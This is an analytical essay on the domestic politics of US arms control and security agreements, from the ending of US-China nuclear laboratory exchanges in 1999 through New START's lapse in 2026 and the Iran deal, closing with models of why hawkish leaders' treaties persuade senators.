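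American scientists showed their Chinese colleagues how to measure and record such material, control access to it and detect theft. In 1998 the two sides set up a working demonstration in Beijing. They also discussed ways to verify arms agreements. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that Americans visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities during these contacts. They learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels at China's test site, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more accurately.

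Few members of Congress knew much about the exchanges, so the exchanges had few defenders when the laboratories came under attack. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced in the arsenal. The committee also said that China's spying at the laboratories went back decades and almost certainly continued. All nine members, including four Democrats, had approved the report, though one of the Democrats, John Spratt, complained that it treated worst cases as facts.

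By then the Energy Department had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American physicist at Los Alamos, and newspapers had named him as the suspect in the W-88 case. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but never with spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case collapsed after an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. Lee pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Lee had copied large amounts of secret weapons data onto portable tapes, some of which investigators never found, but nobody showed that he had given anything to China.

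American intelligence agencies had concluded in their own assessment in April 1999 that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its work. They could not tell whether China had obtained any blueprints, or how much it owed to spying compared with published research and the skill of its own scientists. Hecker (2026) rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. He led the exchanges and so has a stake in the question, but the agencies' findings do not support that belief either.

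The Cox committee was right that China had spied on American weapons work, but it claimed more than the evidence supported about how much the spying had helped. Neither finding was a good reason to end the exchanges. The committee dated the loss of the W-88 information to between 1984 and 1992, before the exchanges began. The two governments still stopped them in 1999. China had its own reasons to pull back, because the report had accused its scientists of theft and American aircraft had bombed its embassy in Belgrade that same month.

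Some of this work resumed later, away from the weapons laboratories. Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* describes a second demonstration of security equipment in 2005 and an agreement in 2011 to build a training centre in Beijing. The centre opened in 2016 and hosted an American delegation as recently as July 2026, according to Thorpe. But the laboratory exchanges had been suspended for 15 years by 2014, when Zhang proposed reviving them, starting with their least sensitive activities.

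### Laws that outlasted the scandal

Congress acted on its suspicions in the defence act for 2000, which Clinton signed in October 1999. The act restricted visits to the weapons laboratories by citizens of countries the government considered sensitive. It also barred the Pentagon from contacts that might give the Chinese military "inappropriate exposure" to a dozen subjects, including nuclear operations and military uses of space. It exempted search and rescue and humanitarian work. Later defence secretaries could still meet Chinese generals, but they had to plan every exchange to stay within these limits.

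In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, added a broader restriction to a spending law. The Wolf Amendment barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. It also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Wolf objected to China's spying and its treatment of dissidents and religious minorities.

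President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, met Chinese officials anyway a few weeks later. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from conducting diplomacy through an official of his choice. Congress's auditors replied that the meetings had broken the law, which still applied because no court had struck it down. Congress then cut the science office's budget by about a third, a severe penalty for a few meetings that also fell on officials who had nothing to do with them.

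Congress softened the rule later in 2011. NASA and the science office may now work with China if they first certify to Congress that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials known to have violated human rights. NASA has used this procedure for a few projects, including one that let American researchers apply to study Moon rocks collected by China. The restriction does not cover meetings that involve several countries, but in 2013 NASA officials used it to exclude Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets. Wolf told them they had misread it.

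The amendment did not stop China from building its own space station, and there is little sign that it changed how China treats dissidents, though supporters can reasonably point out that China's space programme has close ties to its military. It stays in force because Congress repeats it in its yearly spending laws, and any member who proposed dropping it would have to defend a favour to China. It also covers the White House office that handles much of the government's work on AI, so that office would need a certification or a legal argument to take part in AI talks with China.

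### What Helms received for the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and lets inspectors visit chemical plants as well as military sites. Republican presidents negotiated the treaty, and George Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. The United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the treaty did not require it to give up any weapons it planned to keep.

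Clinton nevertheless failed to win approval at first. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, during the presidential campaign, but the Republican candidate, Bob Dole, wrote to his former colleagues expressing doubts about the treaty. The White House saw its support shrinking and asked for a delay. The treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. If it had not, American companies would face restrictions on trading certain chemicals with members, and no American could serve as an inspector.

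Helms was in no hurry to let the treaty out of his committee. He had long wanted to abolish three agencies that dealt with foreign affairs, and in January 1997 he told Republican leaders that this and other matters should come first. By late April he and his allies had obtained:

- a plan to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency into the State Department, and to bring the foreign aid agency under closer State Department control;
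- a separate Senate vote on a Republican bill against chemical and biological weapons;
- 28 agreed conditions on American membership of the treaty;
- floor votes on five more conditions that the White House opposed.

The White House presented the merger as a reform it wanted anyway, but announced it six days before the vote. Clinton also wrote to Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, promising to consider withdrawing from the treaty if other countries used its provisions on trade and assistance to spread chemical weapons. Lott then declared his support.

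The 28 conditions limited what the United States would pay towards the treaty's costs and required it to keep up its defences against chemical attack. They required inspectors to get a warrant before entering a private plant without its owner's consent. They also barred inspectors from taking samples to laboratories abroad, which made it harder for other countries to check American plants and gave them an excuse to impose the same rule. The Senate removed the five disputed conditions, which would have done more damage. One would have made the United States wait until Russia had ratified, and another until states such as Iran and North Korea had.

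The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. Helms voted against it. Clinton's concessions had persuaded him only to allow the vote, so Clinton needed other Republicans to reassure their colleagues. Senator Richard Lugar led the Republican supporters. Dole changed his mind and appeared with Clinton the day before the vote, and the chemical industry lobbied for approval.

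This was a good bargain for Clinton in 1997. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was the only part of the government whose main job was to promote and manage such agreements. It closed in April 1999, six months before the Senate debated his next treaty.

### The test ban reaches the floor

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had allowed. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996. It can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, including the United States, China and North Korea.

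Clinton had offered safeguards a year before he signed the treaty. Most resembled those the Joint Chiefs had obtained in 1963. The most important addition was a programme to maintain existing warheads through computer simulation and laboratory experiments, costing about $4.5 billion a year. Clinton also promised to consider leaving the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead. These commitments helped win over the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs, but left him little else to offer senators in 1999.

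The treaty reached the Senate in September 1997. Helms refused to hold hearings on it until Clinton submitted two other agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change, which Helms expected to defeat. Clinton would not submit them. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings, and one of them, Byron Dorgan, later threatened to hold up other Senate business.

Meanwhile the Republican Jon Kyl had quietly lobbied his colleagues and found more than the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. On 30 September Lott offered the Democrats an early vote. They had demanded one for months and could hardly refuse, so they agreed the next day. Senators had less than two weeks to prepare, and the committees fitted their hearings into a few days.

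Opponents said the United States could not detect every violation. The treaty's planned network of 321 monitoring stations would reliably detect explosions of about one kiloton, or 1,000 tons of TNT, and often much smaller ones. But a country might hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Days before the debate, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not be sure whether small events at Russia's Arctic test site were nuclear explosions. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site only if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed.

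Supporters replied that such small tests would be of limited use, especially to a country with little experience, and that the treaty would add stations and inspections that the United States could not otherwise get. North Korea's first test, in 2006, supported part of their case, because the unfinished monitoring network detected it even though it was smaller than one kiloton. But North Korea had announced the test in advance, so it did not settle whether an experienced nuclear power could hide one.

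The argument about reliability was that weapons might stop working as they aged without testing. Materials in a warhead decay and crack, and engineers sometimes have to replace parts that are no longer made. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the new programme for maintaining warheads without tests was going well but that they could not guarantee it would succeed. Its most powerful computers and lasers were still years away. The government has judged the arsenal reliable every year since, without a test. Senators in 1999 could not have known that, and the directors' caution gave them a respectable reason to vote against the treaty.

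### Preparation or polarization

By the second week of October, Clinton knew he would lose and asked for a postponement. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter supporting a delay. But the Senate had fixed the timetable by unanimous consent, and a few conservatives refused to change it. Lott also wanted a firm promise that the treaty would not return before the 2000 election, and the Democrats' offer did not satisfy him. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voting "present".

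Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, along with 7 percent of Republicans, according to Kreps and colleagues. In their list of major arms control treaties with the Soviet Union or its successors since 1945, it is the only one that the Senate voted down. They argue that polarization makes approval harder for a Democratic president to win, because the senators he needs are further from his own views and have more to gain from denying him a success. But their model also shows why we can't tell from the vote how much partisanship mattered, since a senator who distrusts the treaty and one who merely wants the president to fail will behave the same way.

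The chemical weapons vote is a more useful comparison. If all 45 Democrats supported a treaty, Clinton needed 22 Republicans to reach two-thirds of the full Senate. He won 29 of 55 for the chemical treaty in 1997 and four of 54 for the test ban in 1999. Relations between the parties had worsened by then, because the House had impeached Clinton and the Senate had tried and acquitted him. But Lugar, who had led Republican support for the chemical treaty, had other reasons to oppose the test ban. He complained about the rushed debate, and also doubted that the treaty could be verified or that the warhead programme would work. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, opposed it too, which left Clinton without a prominent Republican on defence to endorse it. The test ban was also a bigger concession than the chemical treaty, because it restricted weapons that the United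 States intended to keep.

Better preparation would probably have prevented the defeat but not secured approval. If the administration had counted votes in the summer, it could have refused Lott's offer and left the treaty pending. To win, it would have had to convert almost all of the 24 Republicans who wanted a delay, a group that included Lugar and Warner. That would have taken months of hearings and probably further concessions on missile defence, at a time when many Republicans had little wish to help Clinton.

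Clinton afterwards asked John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to find out what might change senators' minds. In January 2001 Shalikashvili recommended approving the treaty and having the Senate and the administration review it together every ten years. George W. Bush, who took office that month, opposed the treaty and never asked for another vote. But he kept the halt in testing that had begun under his father in 1992, and Congress continued to fund the warhead programme that Clinton had offered to win support for the treaty.

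## 2001 to 2018: arms cuts with Russia and the nuclear deal with Iran

George W. Bush preferred to cut nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. In November 2001 he announced that the United States would reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, and suggested to Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that a handshake would be enough. Putin wanted a written agreement, as did Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who wrote to the secretary of state in March 2002 insisting that the Senate vote on any deal. Bush gave way, and he and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty that May.

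### A treaty nobody opposed

The treaty held both countries to the range Bush had already announced. Each had about 6,000 deployed warheads, according to Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*, so this was a cut of roughly two-thirds. But neither country had to destroy any warheads or missiles, and either could store warheads and load them again later. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. The treaty provided for no inspections of its own, and both governments relied on those of START, the 1991 treaty, which would lapse three years before the new limit took effect.

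Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called the arms agreement with Russia "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". Kreps and colleagues record that his attempt to strengthen verification failed by 50 votes to 45, after Biden sided with Richard Lugar, the Foreign Relations Committee's new Republican chairman. Senators settled for conditions such as a yearly report on efforts to improve verification, according to documents published by the Acronym Institute. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) shows that they approved the treaty on 6 March 2003 by 95 votes to 0, with five not voting. The Russian parliament postponed its vote that month over the American decision to invade Iraq, then approved the treaty in May.

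Bush offered no new weapons spending in return. When senators worried about the safety of the warheads Russia took out of service, his officials pointed to $1 billion in aid they had already promised. His reputation surely helped, since he had just taken the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as hawks had long wanted. But the vote is poor evidence of how much a hawk can concede, because Bush conceded almost nothing. He had planned the cuts anyway, relations with Moscow were good, and Democrats preferred a weak treaty to none.

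### The search for nine Republicans

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so 60 bombers with ten weapons each would count as 60 warheads instead of 600. By some counts, the Moscow Treaty had cut deeper.

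Few people expected a fight over New START, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, because military leaders and almost every former Republican secretary of state or defence supported the treaty. Voters were not an obstacle either, since 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. But even with all 58 senators on the Democratic side in favour, Obama needed at least nine Republicans.

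Republican critics complained that New START ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. They also feared that a sentence in the preamble linking offensive and defensive weapons would restrict American missile defences. The Moscow Treaty had left out short-range weapons too, and no senator had voted against it. New START met more opposition partly because Obama was president. He had said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions argued that someone with that philosophy could not be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on "trust us". Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START's inspection rules were new, so senators had more reason to examine the text than they had in 2003.

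Republicans left the bargaining largely to Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. The White House contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. He wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and in May 2010 Obama promised $80 billion for them over ten years.

Republicans took the House and gained six Senate seats in the 2 November elections. In mid-November Obama offered another $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived. Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* quotes a Senate aide as concluding that "the price for New START just went up".

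Most of this money was for work the government had already planned, so the totals overstate the side payment. The Arms Control Association describes the May pledge as an increase of $10 billion. Together, the two offers therefore added about $14 billion, or a sixth of the total.

Obama went ahead without Kyl rather than wait for a Senate with more Republicans, where the treaty would have to pass through committee again. Inspections had stopped when START expired in December 2009, and he argued that each month of delay left the United States knowing less about Russian forces. Two days after Kyl's statement, he appeared with former Republican officials, including Henry Kissinger, who had attacked Reagan's missile treaty in 1987.

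Kreps and colleagues present Bob Corker, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, as the endorser who replaced Kyl. Corker mattered, but others also backed the treaty. On 21 December Defense Secretary Robert Gates urged approval, and Lamar Alexander, a member of the Republican leadership, announced his support. Corker and four other Republicans quickly followed. Alexander also represented Tennessee, where some of the money would help to build a new uranium plant.

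The next day the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with three members not voting (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00298*). Thirteen of the 39 Republicans who voted supported it. Kerry had told reporters that 70 votes was now the equivalent of 95 in the past.

Kyl voted against the treaty but kept the concessions he had won, because the senators who voted yes had relied on the same promises. He also got amendments pressing for faster spending. John McCain likewise secured an amendment on missile defence and then voted no. Obama's concessions persuaded enough other Republicans for the treaty to pass, but they didn't win over Kyl, whom he had spent most of the year courting.

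After Obama and Congress agreed in 2011 to cap federal spending, the laboratories received less than he had pledged, and Republicans accused him of breaking the bargain. Modernisation still continued. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising the whole nuclear arsenal would cost $1.2 trillion over 30 years. This cost should not be attributed to New START, because the missiles and submarines would have aged under any president.

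### "More flexibility"

In March 2012, at a summit in Seoul, a microphone picked up Obama asking Medvedev for patience over missile defence. "After my election I have more flexibility," he said. Medvedev promised to tell Putin, who was about to return as president. Mitt Romney, Obama's likely Republican opponent, called the remark alarming and said Russia was America's "number one geopolitical foe". The next day, Obama said that an election year was a bad time for the consultations an arms agreement required.

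Obama won in November by four percentage points, so the remark can't have hurt him much. The flexibility didn't bring an agreement either. In March 2013 his administration cancelled the fourth phase of its planned missile defence in Europe, the part that worried Russia most. McCain's amendment, which Corker had co-sponsored, had sought assurances that Obama would deploy all four phases. Officials blamed delays and funding cuts, but Republicans remembered what Obama had said in Seoul. In June Obama proposed reducing deployed warheads by up to another third, but Putin showed little interest.

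### The end of New START

Both countries met the treaty's limits by February 2018. Donald Trump's first administration would not extend it unless China joined the talks. When China refused, American negotiators offered a one-year extension alongside a freeze on all warheads, but Russia rejected their terms for verifying the freeze. Biden, who became president two weeks before the treaty was due to expire, extended it for five years.

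Biden did not need the Senate's approval to extend New START, as Reif and Bugos (2021) explain in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. Most Republicans in Congress still criticised him, and Trump's former negotiator said Biden had abandoned "all the leverage one has with the Russians". Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and when Russia then refused to let them resume, the criticism returned with more force. Roger Wicker and three other senior Republicans faulted Biden for extending the treaty "naively", according to Bugos (2023) in *Russia Suspends New START*. Shortly afterwards, in February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, though Exchange Monitor's *Russia to ‘suspend’ participation in New START* (2023) reported that he would keep to the warhead limits.

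A shorter extension would probably have been worse for the United States. A one-year extension would have expired in February 2022, the month Russia invaded Ukraine, when nobody could have negotiated a replacement. Under the longer extension, the two countries exchanged data for another year, and American officials judged that Russia was probably still within the warhead limit at the end of 2022.

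In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. "If it expires, it expires," he said in January, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either country's long-range forces. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes American complaints that the treaty had left out Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

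The lapse did Trump little political harm at home, though Democrats introduced resolutions asking him to negotiate. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits. That morning Trump had said that China would stop its build-up if he gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing to do for me" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

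### What Iran agreed to

Obama did not try to make his next major nuclear agreement a treaty. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, which the European Union had helped to negotiate. Enriching uranium means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in nature to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for a bomb. Iran agreed to:

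- cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and use only 5,060 of them for enrichment for ten years;
- enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of such uranium, for 15 years;
- remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium;
- let inspectors monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mining for 25.

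By a rough calculation, limiting Iran to 5,060 centrifuges instead of 19,000 raised the time it would need to enrich natural uranium for one bomb from between three and four months to about 13. That takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges could do about 0.9 units a year. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time, because most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so the deal had to limit the stock as well.

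In return, the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions. If one of them complained of a serious violation and the dispute went unresolved, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could shield Iran with a veto. Bernard Baruch had wanted to rule out such vetoes in 1946, but the Soviets refused.

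### How Congress got a vote it could not win

In March 2015, during the talks, 47 of the 54 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders, which Tom Cotton of Arkansas had drafted. They warned that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter propaganda and replied that a change of government did not cancel a country's obligations. By Schelling's reasoning, opposition at home might have helped Obama demand more, but the letter cast doubt on whether the United States would keep any bargain. Iran had less reason to make concessions for a promise that might last only 22 months, until Obama left office.

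Corker did not sign. He was working with Democrats on a law to let Congress review the deal, and wanted enough of their votes to override a veto. The Senate passed the bill in May by 98 votes to 1, with only Cotton against, and Obama signed it. The law barred him from waiving sanctions for up to 60 days while Congress reviewed the agreement, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the waivers.

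The review law let 34 senators, the number needed to block a treaty, save the deal by upholding Obama's veto of a resolution against it. Forty-one could prevent the Senate from voting on the resolution at all. Republicans accepted these terms because Obama could otherwise have waived most of the sanctions without any vote.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told Congress in March that the deal would pave Iran's way to a bomb, and opponents spent millions of dollars on advertising. Obama reassured wavering Democrats by promising more military help for Israel and continued pressure on Iran over terrorism. On 10 September, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate on the resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The House voted against the deal by 269 to 162, but its vote had no legal effect.

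### Whether Obama could have had a treaty

Kerry, by then secretary of state, told a House committee that the deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". He was exaggerating, since he had helped New START through the Senate less than five years earlier. But in 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on American law, had fallen five votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. In September 2015 only 42 senators sided with Obama on Iran, 25 fewer than a treaty would have needed, and none was a Republican.

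Obama almost certainly could not have obtained a treaty in 2015, and probably not at any time in his presidency. Some Republicans might have negotiated seriously if he had needed their votes from the start, and needing 67 votes might also have pushed his negotiators to ask for longer limits. But many Republicans wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, which Iran had refused to do through years of sanctions. In Putnam's terms, the two sides' win-sets did not overlap.

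The State Department told Congress that the Iran deal was a set of unsigned political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. This made it easier for the United States to leave, though a treaty would not have prevented it. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, and Trump later left the INF Treaty in the same way. Approval by 67 senators would mainly have given the deal Republican defenders, and perhaps made a Republican president hesitate to leave.

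### Expiry dates, missiles and the American withdrawal

The critics' best argument was that the limit on centrifuges lasted only ten years and the limits on enrichment fifteen, after which Iran could build a large enrichment industry with international consent. Obama himself said that after about 13 years the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero. The deal also left out ballistic missiles. The accompanying UN resolution only "called upon" Iran not to develop missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, whereas an earlier resolution had forbidden it. Sanctions relief also gave Iran money it could spend on armed groups abroad.

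Supporters replied that rejecting the deal would remove the limits at once. They added that Iran's promise never to build a nuclear weapon had no end date, and that a future president would have better intelligence and could still impose sanctions or use force. They also argued that Iran would have wanted something in return for any new restriction on missiles, and that a missile is much less dangerous without a nuclear warhead. This was a persuasive case for the deal over no deal, but it did not address the worry about the 2030s, when the United States would have had to negotiate again after giving up much of its economic pressure.

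The review law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. Trump, who had promised to undo the deal, certified compliance twice in 2017 and then refused. Congress then had 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast procedure, but the Republicans who controlled it let the deadline pass. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore sanctions himself, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. A CNN poll published that day found that 63 percent of Americans wanted to stay in the deal and 29 percent wanted to leave, but most Republican voters supported him.

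Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The deal would have limited it to 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent until about 2031. Withdrawal brought on earlier the danger that critics had expected in the 2030s, and it won no limits on missiles. Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions in September 2025 through the procedure that no one could veto. A war in Iran was on the agenda when the three presidents met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit with calls for fewer* (2026).

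### What the deal cost Rouhani and Zarif

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013 by promising to end the country's isolation. Iranian elections are not free, because a council of clerics and lawyers decides who may run, but voters have a meaningful choice among the approved candidates. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who outranked the president, permitted the talks but never fully endorsed their result. Parliament approved the deal in October 2015 by 161 votes to 59. The head of Iran's nuclear agency said that in a session before the vote, a member threatened to kill him and bury him in cement at the Arak reactor.

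Voters rewarded Rouhani at first, re-electing him in 2017 with 57 percent of the vote after oil exports recovered. After Trump withdrew from the deal, Iran's currency lost more than half its value within months. In August 2018 parliament dismissed two of Rouhani's ministers and summoned him for questioning about the economy. Zarif offered to resign in February 2019, after officials left him out of a visit by Syria's president, but Rouhani rejected the resignation. That May Khamenei said he had never had much faith in the way the two men carried out the deal.

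Hardliners won parliament in 2020 and the presidency in 2021, each time after the Guardian Council disqualified many of their rivals. In 2024 the council barred Rouhani from standing for the body that chooses the supreme leader. Zarif returned to government as a vice president that year, but resigned under pressure in March 2025.

Rouhani's opponents disliked him before the deal, and many Iranians blamed his government for corruption and for raising petrol prices, so the agreement does not explain all of this. But he had staked his reputation on the claim that concessions would bring economic relief, and an American president withdrew that relief. Khamenei, whose backing the negotiators needed most, had kept enough distance from the deal to blame them for the loss.

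### Obama, Xi and commercial hacking

In the summer of 2015, Obama faced calls to cancel Xi's first state visit because American officials suspected China of stealing the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government. Among the Republican candidates for president, Scott Walker said Obama should call off the visit, Marco Rubio wanted to downgrade it, and Trump said he would skip the state dinner and give Xi a McDonald's hamburger. Obama went ahead with the visit, but let it be known that he was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Two weeks before the visit, Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to settle the matter.

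On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. They also agreed on regular meetings between ministers and a hotline for complaints. The promise was non-binding, so it needed no vote. It did not cover spying for national security, which both countries wanted to continue, so it would not have forbidden the theft of the personnel records. It had no inspection system, so each government had to rely on its own intelligence and on what private security firms could see.

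Within a month of the announcement, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had since tried to break into American technology and drug companies. FireEye, another firm, studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China and found that successful intrusions had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. Most of the drop came before Xi's visit. It began around mid-2014, shortly after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and while Xi was tightening his control over the army. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. The promise probably helped keep commercial theft down for a year or two.

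Trump's administration reaffirmed the commitment in October 2017, despite his earlier remarks about the visit that produced it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, an official at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese hacking had dropped markedly after 2015 but was now well outside the agreement's limits. A month later prosecutors charged two men with working with China's security ministry to steal secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. The Justice Department accused China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

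## What research from 1988 to 2025 says about hawks, doves and voters

Republican presidents seem to have won approval for arms agreements more easily than Democrats, but there have been too few agreements to be sure. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major agreements with Moscow since 1945. Republicans signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved them all, though approval of two, signed in 1974 and 1976, took until 1990. Democrats signed six, and the Senate approved four. Even if a president's party made no difference, there would be about a one in seven chance that Democrats had signed both unapproved agreements.

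Opinion polls have a different weakness, because voters may be judging the rival state as much as their own president. In 1988 the political scientist Miroslav Nincic published a study of how Americans rated their presidents' policies towards the Soviet Union. Goldfien uses it to show that approval of Carter's policy fell while he sought cooperation, whereas approval of Reagan's rose sharply once he dealt with Moscow more actively. This pattern fits the hawk's advantage, but Soviet actions could also explain it, since the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan under Carter and agreed to destroy its medium-range missiles under Reagan.

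### Why anyone should believe a hawk

Voters have no obvious reason to trust a hawk who suddenly proposes peace more than a dove, because the hawk may be naive, short of votes or thinking of his place in history. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, start from the premise that a government has intelligence reports and expert advice that voters never see. It can't just tell voters what it has learned, because they are also unsure of its ideology and may suspect it of passing off its preferences as facts. They therefore judge a policy together with the politician who proposes it. Cukierman and Tommasi identify conditions in which a governing party improves its electoral prospects by proposing something out of character.

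Similarly, a surgeon who advises against an operation is more convincing than one who recommends it, because people expect surgeons to favour operating.

In *The Politics of Risking Peace*, Schultz (2005) added a rival who might take advantage of a friendly gesture. In his model, two countries deal with each other twice, and one of them holds an election in between. Neither knows at the start whether cooperation is possible. When trust is low and conflict would be very damaging, the leader most likely to make the first move is a moderate from the more hawkish party. Doves are better at getting a rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. This is plausible because a dove who succeeds a hawk will usually want to continue cooperating, while a hawk who succeeds a dove may not.

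### What a signature reveals

Kreps and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula. A politician's satisfaction with the state of the world is

(1 − m) + g·m/(m + m′)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and m′ is the rival's share. The first part, 1 − m, is what remains for everything else. The fraction m/(m + m′) is the country's portion of the two sides' combined military effort, and it stands for how much the country gets of whatever they are competing over, such as territory or influence. The number g measures hawkishness, meaning how much the politician cares about that competition.

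In an invented example, the home country spends 0.2 and its rival 0.1. A treaty would halve both amounts, to 0.1 and 0.05, but the rival might cheat and stay at 0.1. With no treaty, a dove whose g is 0.5 scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.3, or 1.133. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.5) | 1.133 | 1.233 | 1.150 |
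| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.400 | 1.500 | 1.350 |

The numbers can only be compared along a row, because the two presidents value things differently. Both gain from the treaty if the rival complies. If it cheats, the hawk loses 0.05, but the dove still gains about 0.017, because he already thought the country was spending too much on its military. When the rival spends 0.1, the dove would ideally spend about 0.124, while the hawk is content with 0.2.

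Suppose the president knows whether the rival will cheat and most senators don't. If the hawk signs, those senators can infer that the rival will comply, because signing with a cheater would leave him worse off. They learn nothing if the dove signs, because he would have signed either way. With these figures, the dividing line between hawk and dove is a g of 0.6.

A sufficiently extreme hawk has no such advantage, because he will refuse even the smallest cut that the rival would accept, so there will be no treaty to approve. Moderate hawks and others near the centre do have the advantage. This agrees with Schultz's earlier result, but he helped write both papers, so the two findings are not fully independent.

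Senators who don't trust a dove can't safely approve every treaty he brings them, because he would then also bring treaties that the rival meant to break. Suppose he loses 0.05 if the Senate rejects a treaty, and doubtful senators approve three times in four. A dove who expects the rival to cheat then gains 0.017 three times in four and loses 0.05 one time in four, so on average he gains almost nothing by trying. But the senators also reject a quarter of the treaties that would have been safe.

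### Why a bought endorsement still persuades people

An expert's endorsement can prevent these mistakes. Her colleagues can learn from her support even if they know that the president gave her something in return, because how much she demands depends on what she knows.

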